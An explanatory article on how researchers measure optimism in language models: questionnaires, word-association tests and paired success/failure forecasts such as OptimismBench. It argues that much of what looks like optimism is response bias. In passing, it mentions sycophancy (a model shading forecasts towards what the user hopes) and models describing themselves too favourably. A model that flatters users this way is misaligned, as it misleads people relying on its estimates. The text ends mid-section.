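# Measuring Stable Optimism in Language Models

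## Optimism in people and in language models

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. People now ask them to judge plans and risks as well as to write, and the answers are often probabilities. Researchers study whether some models tend to expect good outcomes when making these judgments, and whether this tendency persists when the topic, the wording or the model's assigned role changes.

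Suppose a user shows two models the same business plan for a bakery and asks for the chance that it will still be trading in three years. One model answers 70%, the other 45%. The first model may be more optimistic, but its higher answer has other possible explanations. It may be correct. The model may favour high numbers, in which case it would also give a high figure for the chance that the bakery closes. Or the prompt may have made it obvious that the user wants to open the bakery, and the model may have given the answer the user was hoping for. The models might also interpret "still trading" differently, with only one of them counting a bakery that changed owners.

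Psychologists faced most of these problems decades ago, when they tried to measure optimism in people. They ended up with two concepts that are both called optimism but have little else in common.

### Two human concepts

The psychologists Michael Scheier and Charles Carver introduced dispositional optimism in 1985. *Effects of Optimism on Psychological and Physical Well-Being* (Scheier and Carver, 1992) restates their formal definition, which is essentially a general expectation that one's life will bring good outcomes and not bad ones. They treat this expectation as a part of personality that is fairly stable across time and situations, and use it to explain why people who think a goal is within reach keep working towards it when progress slows, while people who think it is out of reach give up.

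Optimism does not depend on the reason for the expectation. Carver's *Optimism* gives the example of a patient who expects to get through the side effects of chemotherapy. She is an optimist whether she is counting on her own fortitude or on an oncologist who knows how to treat side effects. But she is expressing a belief in her own abilities, which psychologists call self-efficacy, only if she is counting on her fortitude.

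Neil Weinstein's concept of unrealistic optimism refers to an error in how people judge their own chances. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On the whole, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student might be right, but the group as a whole cannot be, because its members' chances can't on average be better than the group's average.

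A person can be a dispositional optimist without making any mistake, because someone with good health, savings and helpful friends has reason to expect things to go well. Optimism is unrealistic only when a judgment fails to meet some standard, and researchers have long disagreed about which standard to use.

### How rare events can imitate optimism

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that perfectly unbiased people could produce Weinstein's pattern for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future and answers honestly on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other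 94% are a little below the average risk and circle −1. The group average is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

A researcher using Weinstein's method would read that as optimism, although nobody in the example is wrong. To bring the average back to zero, the unlucky 6% would have to answer more than fifteen times as far from zero as everyone else, but the scale stops at 3. Small samples tend to contain too few of the rare cases, which pushes the average further below zero. With five future patients in a hundred instead of six, it falls to −0.80.

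The third mechanism does not depend on the rating scale. People estimate probabilities imperfectly, and because probabilities are bounded at 0 and 100%, errors tend to pull their estimates towards the middle. People therefore overestimate how common a rare disease is. In Harris and colleagues' simulations, this also makes sensible estimates of personal risk look optimistic compared with the average risk they assume.

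Unlike real optimism, the statistical account predicts that people will look pessimistic about rare good events. Harris and colleagues tested this on 102 women studying at Cardiff University, using 40 events and a longer scale, from −5 to +5. The students rated their own chances as below average for bad events (−0.32), as Weinstein would expect, but also for good ones (−0.46). They thought they were more likely than their peers to own a home, which they considered common, and less likely to marry a millionaire, which they considered very rare. The perceived frequency of an event accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its desirability explained no additional variation.

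Defenders of unrealistic optimism reply that the objection mainly concerns one kind of evidence, comparisons with an average person pooled over a group. Absolute evidence instead compares a person's estimate with the actual odds. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* gives the example of a person who overestimates the chance of winning the lottery. This comparison doesn't use a scale from −3 to +3. The reply seems fair, though it means that the case for unrealistic optimism must rest on studies where the real odds are known.

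Replications have not settled the argument, because a statistical artifact should replicate just as well as a bias. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists a 2020 repeat of a later Weinstein study that found the comparative effect again, but weaker, at 0.40 standard deviations. A separate dispute concerns whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Critics including Harris and Hahn reported in 2022 that the same lopsided revision appears for neutral events, where optimism could not be the cause. According to FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, Garrett and Sharot, who are on the other side of this dispute, failed to reproduce that result in 2023.

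Tests of language models should also account for the pull towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model moves every probability 40% of the way towards 50%. It would give a venture with a true 10% chance of success a 26% chance, which looks 16 points too optimistic, and a venture with a true 90% chance a 74% chance, which looks 16 points too pessimistic. On a test made up only of long shots, this model would look optimistic.

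### The questionnaire for dispositional optimism

Scheier and Carver's concept has a standard test, the revised Life Orientation Test (LOT-R). The University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)* gives its full text, ten statements to agree or disagree with. Four are fillers, such as "I enjoy my friends a lot", and are not scored. Three are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more optimism, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." The other three are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less optimism, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will."

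Each answer earns 0 points for strong disagreement up to 4 for strong agreement. In the scoring key in Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism*, the reverse-keyed items are numbers 3, 7 and 9. Writing x₁ for the answer to item 1, and so on, the total is

LOT-R = x₁ + x₄ + x₁₀ + (4 − x₃) + (4 − x₇) + (4 − x₉),

which runs from 0 to 24. The reversal guards against yes-saying. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets 12 points from the forward items and none from the reversed ones, and lands on 12, exactly in the middle. Without the reversed items the same habit would produce a perfect optimist.

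However, a high score on one half only weakly predicts a low score on the other. Hinz, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Temporal stability of optimism and pessimism (LOT-R) over 6 years* (2024), found a correlation of −0.24 between the optimism items and the pessimism items in their first survey, and −0.36 in their second. Carver mentions yes-saying as one possible cause, since a person who tends to agree will score high on both halves. Expecting good things and not expecting bad things may also be partly separate.

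Carver describes a continuum on which optimists and pessimists are defined relative to each other, so there is no score at which a person becomes an optimist. The German adults whom Hinz and colleagues surveyed averaged 16.65, well above the scale's midpoint. A person who scores 14 is therefore on the optimistic side of the scale but less optimistic than the average respondent.

Researchers usually measure how stable optimism is with a test-retest correlation. They give people the questionnaire twice and see whether they keep their places in the ranking. Hinz and colleagues tested 4,965 people in Leipzig twice, six years apart, and found a correlation of 0.61 for the total score. A group of university students retested after five weeks had a correlation of 0.74. For the original English version, *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists correlations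 of 0.68 after 4 months, 0.60 after 12, 0.56 after 24 and 0.79 after 28, the last from only 21 students. Earlier German and Colombian samples gave values from 0.43 to 0.69 for the questionnaire's scales. The lowest values probably come from the three-item halves, because total scores in patient samples ranged from 0.60 to 0.69.

These figures measure how stable people's rank was, not how stable their scores were. In Leipzig the average score rose by 0.44 points over the six years, but a uniform rise would not change the correlation. The figures also understate the stability of the underlying trait, because a six-item questionnaire measures it with noise. Hinz and colleagues reported an internal consistency for the total score of 0.66 in the first survey and 0.73 in the second. The standard correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of these two values,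 which gives 0.61 / √(0.66 × 0.73), or about 0.88. This estimate is rough because the two halves of the questionnaire are only loosely correlated.

A human trait that psychologists call stable shows a correlation of around 0.6 when people retake a short questionnaire some years later. Language models can be compared against this figure, but their second test has to differ in something other than time, such as the language of the question or the role the model is given, because time does little to a model whose internal settings stay fixed. There are also far fewer models than people, which makes the estimated correlation less precise. With sixteen models, a correlation of 0.61 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.85.

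### What the trait would be in a language model

Chatbots are trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Given the opening of a bakery owner's pitch to a bank, or of a bank's rejection letter, it writes the rest. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding responses that people or other programs rate highly. A user or company can then assign the assistant a persona, which is a character or role such as a cautious accountant or a start-up coach. Developers can also train a persona into the model.

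Each layer could change how hopeful the forecasts are. If a model gives the bakery a 70% chance when playing a coach and 40% when playing an accountant, it is not obvious which forecast, if either, is the model's own.

Researchers also cannot copy the human tests unchanged. The LOT-R asks about "my future". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) followed Weinstein's comparison closely, asking models how likely an abstract subject was to face a good or bad situation, and then how likely the model itself was to face it. For most events in a human life, the second question has no clear correct answer, and a model that answers it may be imitating a person. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) instead used third-person scenarios, which at least concern events that can happen, and asked 16 models for the chance that each scenario would turn out well and, separately,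 the chance that it would turn out badly.

For a model, then, the trait is best defined through its forecasts about the world. An optimistic model has a valence tilt: its estimates lean towards the good outcome, whichever way the question is put, and the lean recurs across topics, wordings and roles. A simple way to write this down uses p for the true chance of success in percent, θ for the valence tilt and b for response bias, a pull towards high or low numbers regardless of what the question is about:

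stated chance of success = p + θ + b

stated chance of failure = (100 − p) − θ + b

The tilt raises one answer and lowers the other, while response bias moves both in the same direction. The formulas leave out random noise and the limits of 0 and 100 on real estimates, but they are enough to distinguish the explanations for the bakery's 70%. The numbers in the table are invented. The reference forecaster has neither tilt nor response bias and gives the bakery 45%.

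| Forecaster | Success, hopeful user | Failure, hopeful user | Success, doubtful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Valence tilt of 25 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Response bias of 25 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 30 | 20 |

The last three forecasters all answer 70 to the user's original question. Response bias can be detected by also asking about failure. Cho and Koshiyama found something like it in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, whose average estimates for success and failure were both above 50, by about 7 and 6 points. Both averages could not be above 50 if the model's paired answers added up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama describe this pattern as joint inflation, not directional optimism. Sycophancy, shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, can be detected by changing the user's hopes, because a sycophantic model looks pessimistic with a gloomy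 user.

Overconfidence also differs from optimism. An overconfident model overestimates its abilities or the accuracy of its answers, and it can do this while predicting a bad outcome. A model that is 99% sure the bakery will fail, but is right about such things only 70% of the time, is overconfident but not optimistic. Carver draws a similar distinction between optimism and self-efficacy. Tone is also separate from optimism. One model may congratulate the user and compliment the sourdough, then put the bakery's chance of survival at 20%, while another may list every risk in the plan and still put it at 80%.

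### Relative and absolute optimism

The table does not rule out the most ordinary explanation, that 70% is correct. Whether that matters depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

Relative optimism compares models with each other on the same questions. Take one model A and another model B, and subtract B's answers from A's. The true chance p appears in both and cancels:

difference on success = (θ_A − θ_B) + (b_A − b_B)

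difference on failure = −(θ_A − θ_B) + (b_A − b_B)

Half the difference between these two lines is θ_A − θ_B, the difference in tilt. If A answers 70 for the good outcome and 30 for the bad one, while B answers 45 and 55, the result is (25 + 25) / 2 = 25 points. If A instead answers 70 and 80, the result is (25 − 25) / 2 = 0, because A simply gives higher numbers than B for both outcomes. The calculation doesn't require knowing what happened to the bakery. One plan is still too few, because A may have noticed something about this bakery that B missed. Over many unrelated plans, such insights should favour the good outcome about as often as the bad one, so a difference that stays in the same direction begins to look like a trait.

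To measure absolute optimism, researchers have to compare a model's estimates with the true probability of success, p. They can't learn p from whether a single bakery survives, so they need a large set of plans with known outcomes. Suppose the two models' estimates average 70% and 45% over a hundred such plans. If 40 plans succeed, both models are too optimistic, by 30 points and 5 points. If 75 succeed, both are too pessimistic, and the more optimistic model is more accurate. The difference between the models is 25 points in either case.

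Most of what researchers can easily measure is relative. Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios have no outcomes to check against, and they advise reading the size of their scores relative to other models. Carver likewise interprets a person's score by comparing it with other people's. In Weinstein's comparison, a person instead compares a forecast for themselves with one for a peer. A relative measure cannot detect anything the whole group shares. If every model overrated new bakeries by 20 points, a ranking would still put some models at the pessimistic end, and a user who picked one of those for a cautious second opinion would get an inflated number.

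## Questionnaires and word-association tests

### The optimism questionnaire given to models

The simplest way to look for optimism in a language model is to give it the questionnaire that psychologists give to people. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, did this with the LOT-R, one of thirteen psychological scales in their PsychoBench test suite. They tested five models from OpenAI and Meta. They told each model to reply only with numbers, because chatbots often decline to answer questions about their feelings. Each model took the questionnaire ten times, with the questions in a new order each time. They also gave GPT-4 the questions in a Caesar cipher, a simple letter-shifting code, because earlier work had found that its safety training has less effect on conversations in cipher.

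For comparison they used the scores of 1,288 people in the UK.

| Respondent | Mean LOT-R score (0 to 24) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 19.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, questions in cipher | 19.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| People in the UK | 14.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 12.7 | 3.7 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that language models, apart from the smallest Llama, are more optimistic than the average person. These models are long out of date, but their scores still show how hard it is to interpret a model's answers to a questionnaire.

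Yes-saying can't explain the high scores, since a model that agreed strongly with all six scored items would get 12, the midpoint. To reach 24 in all ten runs, text-davinci-003 must have agreed strongly with the three hopeful statements and disagreed strongly with the three gloomy ones every time. It may still have been choosing answers that make a good impression. PsychoBench includes a 21-question scale that detects when people describe themselves too favourably, with questions such as whether all their habits are good ones. People average about 7 on it, while text-davinci-003 averaged 17.8 and GPT-4 18.0.

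The lowest score, Llama 2 7B's average of 12.7 with a standard deviation of 3.7, may reflect random answering. Picking all six answers at random would give an average of 12 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A score near the middle can come from a balanced outlook, from agreeing with everything or from noise, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

GPT-4's answers also show that the distinction between optimism and self-efficacy, the belief in one's own abilities, matters for models. GPT-4 averaged 39.9 out of 40 on a self-efficacy scale, compared with 29.6 for people, but its optimism score was the second lowest of the five models.

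### Separating the trait from response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out a formal way to find out how much of a questionnaire score comes from the trait and how much from response bias. They treat every answer as the sum of the scale's midpoint, the respondent's trait, the respondent's response bias and random noise. With m for the midpoint, θ for how far the trait lies above or below it, and b for response bias, this gives

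answer to a forward-keyed item = m + θ + b + noise

answer to a reverse-keyed item = m − θ + b + noise

These have the same structure as the formulas for the stated chances of success and failure, with the trait in place of the valence tilt. Averaging over many items shrinks the noise. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, then

θ = (F − R) / 2

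b = (F + R) / 2 − m

The LOT-R uses a scale from 0 to 4, with a midpoint of 2. The table applies the formulas to four invented models. Its last column gives the total each model would get on a badly designed test with six forward items and no reverse ones.

| Model | F | R | Trait θ | Bias b | LOT-R total | Total with forward items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15 | 21 |
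| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 12 | 24 |

On the real LOT-R, the bias cancels and the total equals 12 + 6θ, so model C correctly ranks as the most optimistic. On the forward-only test, model D gets a perfect score for agreeing with everything, and C, which tends to disagree, drops to the bottom alongside B. The balanced total ranks the models correctly but doesn't show the bias. A and B both score 15, although A leans heavily towards agreement. Huang and colleagues' results table gives only the total for each model, so b can't be calculated from it.

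### What the answers of 56 models reflected

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and 46 were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models completed 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure a single trait. Five came from a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, some with questionnaires and some with choices between gambles.

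People who agree with a forward item such as "I worry about things" usually disagree with a reverse item such as "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 human respondents, the correlation between the forward and reverse averages for neuroticism was −0.82. Among the 56 models it was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with the anxious statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones.

If trait and bias are independent, this correlation, ρ, gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

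bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the bias share was (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it was 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Five of the models answered every question with the same number. Without them, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so the bias share was still about 78–87%.

The share describes only the differences between models, so it would also be high if all 56 had the same strong trait. That does not seem to have happened here, since the estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale.

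Response bias also makes a poor questionnaire look good. Psychologists judge a questionnaire's consistency partly by whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, after flipping the scores of the reverse items. Suppose respondents differ only in bias. Items keyed the same way then correlate at +1, and items keyed in opposite ways correlate at −1. In a test of six forward items, all 15 pairs correlate at +1, so the test looks perfectly consistent. In a test with three forward and three reverse items, like the LOT-R, 6 pairs correlate at +1 and 9 at −1, for an average of −0.2.

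Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated with apparent consistency at −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. The result held in all ten conditions they tried, which varied whether the prompt included earlier questions, how the researchers extracted the answer and which end of the scale came first. Leaving out the reverse items that contain a negation barely changed the personality results, so confusion over words like "not" was not the cause.

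Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so the bias was not simply yes-saying, which is why Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from sycophancy. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models, whose typical bias was about the same as a typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Half of the models in the panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The 81–90% figure therefore probably overstates the problem for the most capable models, but ten proprietary models are too few to establish by how much.

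Meyer and colleagues estimated the bias share for personality, not optimism, so their figure may not hold for the LOT-R or for forecasts. Their method applies to both, but it has a limitation that matters especially for optimism. A model that always picks the more attractive answer will agree with hopeful statements and disagree with gloomy ones, and the formulas count this pattern as trait. Reverse-scored items therefore don't help explain text-davinci-003's perfect score.

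### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models with the same 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, a 44-item inventory and eleven tests of related characteristics.

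The researchers needed many respondents to calculate the usual statistics, so they simulated 1,250 with each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with different wordings of the instructions and the answer scale. Each prompt asked the model to answer in line with one description, such as "I like to remodel homes" or "My favorite holiday is Halloween." A model passed if its answers were consistent within each trait, if the long and short inventories agreed much more about the same trait than about different traits, and if its scores were related to the other tests at least as strongly as people's scores are. Some models passed, and larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better.

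The main difference between the two studies is that Serapio-García and colleagues treat each of the 1,250 characters played by a single model as a respondent, while Meyer and colleagues treat the model itself as the respondent and assign it no character. A model may answer a personality test very consistently when playing characters, but this is little evidence of whether it is more outgoing than another model.

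Meyer and colleagues say that earlier reliability figures, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues, need checking for response bias. The criticism seems weaker for Serapio-García and colleagues than for most studies, because the 300-item inventory has roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items, and response bias lowers consistency on a balanced test. A model that answers such a test consistently across characters is probably responding to what the statements mean. It can therefore be true both that capable models portray a personality coherently and that the differences between models answering as themselves are mostly bias.

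Applied to optimism, the design of Serapio-García and colleagues would show whether a model can answer like an optimist or a pessimist, but not which one it resembles when a user asks about a bakery, for example. Meyer and colleagues chose to test models in their default state because it is closest to how people use them, though they accept that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an individual model.

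Questionnaire answers are also useful only if they are related to what a model does elsewhere. Serapio-García and colleagues report that when they used adjectives to instruct models to show more or less of a trait, the change carried over into the social media posts the models wrote. But the same instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two were almost certain to agree. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a questionnaire for language models from scratch, with 300 items on twelve kinds of behaviour that models can show. The 25 models tested described themselves in a stable way, but these descriptions did not predict their behaviour.

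### Sorting words into comedy and tragedy

An indirect test avoids asking models to describe themselves. *Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called the Core Sentiment Inventory, based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's attitudes from how they sort words. The inventory contains the 5,000 most frequent English nouns and verbs, and the 5,000 most frequent Chinese ones, from a large collection of chats and training examples. It leaves out adjectives and adverbs because a word like "good" would determine the answer.

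The prompt lists 30 words at a time and asks the model to decide quickly whether each one makes it think more of "comedy" or "tragedy". The model does this twice for the whole inventory, with the words in a different order. Ma and colleagues then calculate three scores:

optimism = words labelled "comedy" both times / 5,000

pessimism = words labelled "tragedy" both times / 5,000

neutrality = all other words / 5,000

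The table gives the first two scores as percentages for the six models they tested, all now old. The neutrality score is the remaining percentage.

| Model | Optimism, English | Pessimism, English | Optimism, Chinese | Pessimism, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 13 | 68 | 16 |
| Qwen2 72B | 60 | 23 | 53 | 27 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | 57 | 26 | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 27 | 48 | 25 |
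| GPT-4 (1106) | 47 | 26 | 65 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 31 | 28 | 48 |

Ma and colleagues interpret these results as mostly optimistic, except for Llama 3.1 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher than both versions of GPT-4, as it did on the LOT-R, but two tests will agree on the order of two models half the time by chance.

The inventory probably does not measure optimism in the sense of expecting good outcomes. Among the most frequent words, GPT-4o assigned "is", "you" and "create" to comedy, and "was", "time" and "information" to tragedy. None of these words names an event that might turn out well or badly. Even when a word does suggest an outcome, association and expectation can differ. A model might link "surgery" with tragedy but correctly estimate that a patient's chance of surviving an appendix removal is well above 90%. Similarly, it might link "bakery" with comedy because bakeries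 are cheerful places, yet estimate that the business has a 20% chance of lasting three years.

A preference for one of the labels could also produce the scores. Suppose that a model associates 1,500 of the 5,000 words with comedy, 1,500 with tragedy and 2,000 with neither. Its scores can vary without any change in these associations, depending on how it labels the last 2,000 words. If it labels them all "comedy", its optimism score is 70% and its pessimism score is 30%. If it labels them all "tragedy", the two scores are reversed. If it picks at random, half of them get different labels in the two runs, and both scores are 40%.

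Ma and colleagues tested three of the models with other pairs of labels, and the results suggest that this is a real problem. With "good" and "bad" in place of "comedy" and "tragedy", Llama 3.1's English optimism score rose from 45% to 74%, moving it from the lowest of the three to the highest. Qwen2 rose from 60% to 64%, while GPT-4o fell from 48% to 43%. GPT-4o also gave many more neutral answers, and its pessimism score dropped from 27% to 9%. With "enjoyable" and "unpleasant", Llama 3.1 scored 54%, almost level with Qwen2.

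Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of labels changes the scores but consider the overall profiles comparable. That is hard to reconcile with the change in ranking. The shift means that the score depends on the labels as well as on the model, although it doesn't prove that the models prefer certain labels, since a word like "government" could be more tragic than bad. The inventory has no equivalent of a reverse-keyed item. One remedy would be to ask, for half the words, which label fits less well. A model that favours the word "comedy" itself would then choose it for both kinds of question, and the preference would cancel out.

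The models repeated their English labels for 74–86% of the words in the inventory, compared with 52–77% of their answers on the 44-item personality questionnaire. These figures overstate the inventory's advantage in consistency. It has two possible answers where the questionnaire has five, so a model is much more likely to repeat an answer on it by chance, and a model that labelled every word "comedy" would be perfectly consistent.

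Ma and colleagues' main evidence that the inventory measures something real is a story-writing test. They gave each model five words from the inventory and asked for a story that used them. Between zero and five of the words were ones the model had linked with tragedy, and the rest were ones it had linked with comedy. They used 100 sets of words for each of these six mixes. Qwen2 72B then rated how tragic each story was, from 1 to 10. The correlation between the share of tragedy words and the tragedy rating was above 0.85.

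This shows that a model tends to write sadder stories from the words it labelled as tragic. One set that led to a sad story was "tears, warning, adult, beliefs, spirits". Most writers would probably write something gloomy from these words, whatever their outlook. A stricter test would give each model words chosen using a different model's labels and check whether the correlation fell.

The correlation also comes from changing the words within each model. It does not show that a model with an optimism score of 73% writes happier stories than one with 45%, which would be needed to treat the score as a trait of the model. The nearest evidence is that differences between a model's Chinese and English stories matched the differences in its scores. None of this tests forecasts, so it is unknown whether models that favour "comedy" also estimate higher chances of success.

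### Comparing the model with someone else

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses a version of Weinstein's test that comes closer to a forecast because it asks for percentages. The 2024 evaluation covered 20 models and used 200 business scenarios. The score is the difference between a model's estimates for itself and for the other person, divided by the larger estimate, with the sign set so that a positive score means optimism.

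GPT-4o's average score was 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model would get that score if it gave itself a 70% chance of a good event and the other person 60%, since 10 / 70 = 0.14. The size of the score is hard to interpret because the gap is divided by the larger answer. The same ten-point gap on a less likely bad event, 30% for the other person and 20% for the model, gives 10 / 30 = 0.33.

Taking a difference removes much of the response bias, because a pull towards high numbers raises both answers. But it removes general optimism in the same way, so a model that gave everyone, itself included, a 95% chance of success would score zero.

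## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

### How OptimismBench works

OptimismBench asks models about other people's plans, so it doesn't rely on self-descriptions or on comparing the model with someone else. Cho and Koshiyama published it in July 2026. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about it.

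Each scenario comes with two questions that differ by as few words as possible, such as one about the chance that a student passes an exam and one about the chance that the student does not pass. The model sees one question at a time and replies with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. Cho and Koshiyama asked each question five to ten times. They told the model to act as an outside observer and to estimate the chance of the outcome regardless of whether it would be good or bad.

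The scenarios contain no statistics and are meant to be ambiguous enough that sensible estimates could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%. Because there is no correct answer to compare with, the test relies on a rule of probability. The student will either pass or not pass, so the two answers should add up to 100.

Earlier studies had used the same rule. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked models to rate claims and their negations separately. GPT-4o's two answers missed a total of 100 by more than ten points in 59% of pairs. They counted only the size of each miss, while OptimismBench also keeps its direction, in a score called Skew:

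Skew = stated chance of success − (100 − stated chance of failure)

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. If a model gives the student a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing, its Skew is 70 − 60 = +10. Cho and Koshiyama average the Skew over the scenarios and interpret a positive result as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

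| Model | Developer | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
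| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 models have positive scores, and the two exceptions are large Anthropic models. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two or three points on either side of each score, and none includes zero.

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama added 15 questions whose answer is stated or easy to work out, such as a student's chance of getting into a programme that admits 25% of applicants. All the models gave the right figure, and the average Skew was zero. They conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to form its own estimate. The control shows that the models can subtract from 100, but it can't show which kind of bias affects the other questions, because neither a valence tilt nor a response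 bias can change a number that a model copies from the text.

### What Skew measures

The formulas for valence tilt (θ) and response bias (b) show what the score picks up. Putting the two stated chances into the definition of Skew gives

Skew = (p + θ + b) − (100 − ((100 − p) − θ + b))

= (p + θ + b) − (p + θ − b)

= 2b

The true chance p and the tilt θ both cancel, which leaves twice the response bias. If the formulas are right, Skew measures the pull towards high or low numbers, not optimism. Asking both questions was supposed to separate the two.

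Rearranging the definition as success + failure − 100 makes the problem easier to see. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in every scenario would only swap the two terms of the sum, so each model would keep the same score, whereas a measure of optimism should change sign.

The table gives the score for four invented pairs of answers and one pair from the abstract of the OptimismBench paper. The last column is half the difference between the two answers, and it is positive when the model's answer for the chance of success is higher than its answer for the chance of failure.

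| Forecaster | Success | Failure | Skew | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent optimist | 90 | 10 | 0 | +40 |
| Coherent pessimist | 10 | 90 | 0 | −40 |
| Overrates success only | 70 | 50 | +20 | +10 |
| Overrates failure only | 50 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| Start-up example in the abstract | 70 | 15 | −15 | +27.5 |

In the start-up example, a model gives a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama use the missing 15 points to illustrate a hidden distortion. Their formula scores these answers at −15, which counts as pessimism, even though the model's estimate for success is far higher than its estimate for failure. The same problem appears in a real example from their appendix, where GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. They label this pair, which has a Skew of −8, pessimistic.

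Skew can detect optimism that affects only one of the two questions. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%. The third forecaster in the table is then correct about the chance of failure but overestimates the chance of success, so its score of +20 comes from optimism. But the fourth forecaster also scores +20, and it is correct about the chance of success and overestimates the chance of failure.

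A positive Skew shows that a model's estimate depends on which outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at 57.3% on average when asked about success, but its answers about failure implied a chance of only 44.2%. Someone who asks this model whether a plan will work therefore gets a more hopeful estimate than someone who asks whether it will fail. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, putting the chance of success at 43.4% when asked about success and implying 51.1% when asked about failure. This effect of wording matters to users, particularly if people with a plan mostly ask whether it will succeed. But it is different from expecting good outcomes, since GPT-5.4-mini also gives an inflated chance of failure to a worried user who asks about failure.

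### The same score on neutral questions

If Skew reflects response bias, it should also appear when neither outcome is good or bad. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) calculated the same sum for such questions, for instance by asking whether one sentence logically follows from another and then whether it does not. The paper used 480 such pairs of questions to test Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model.

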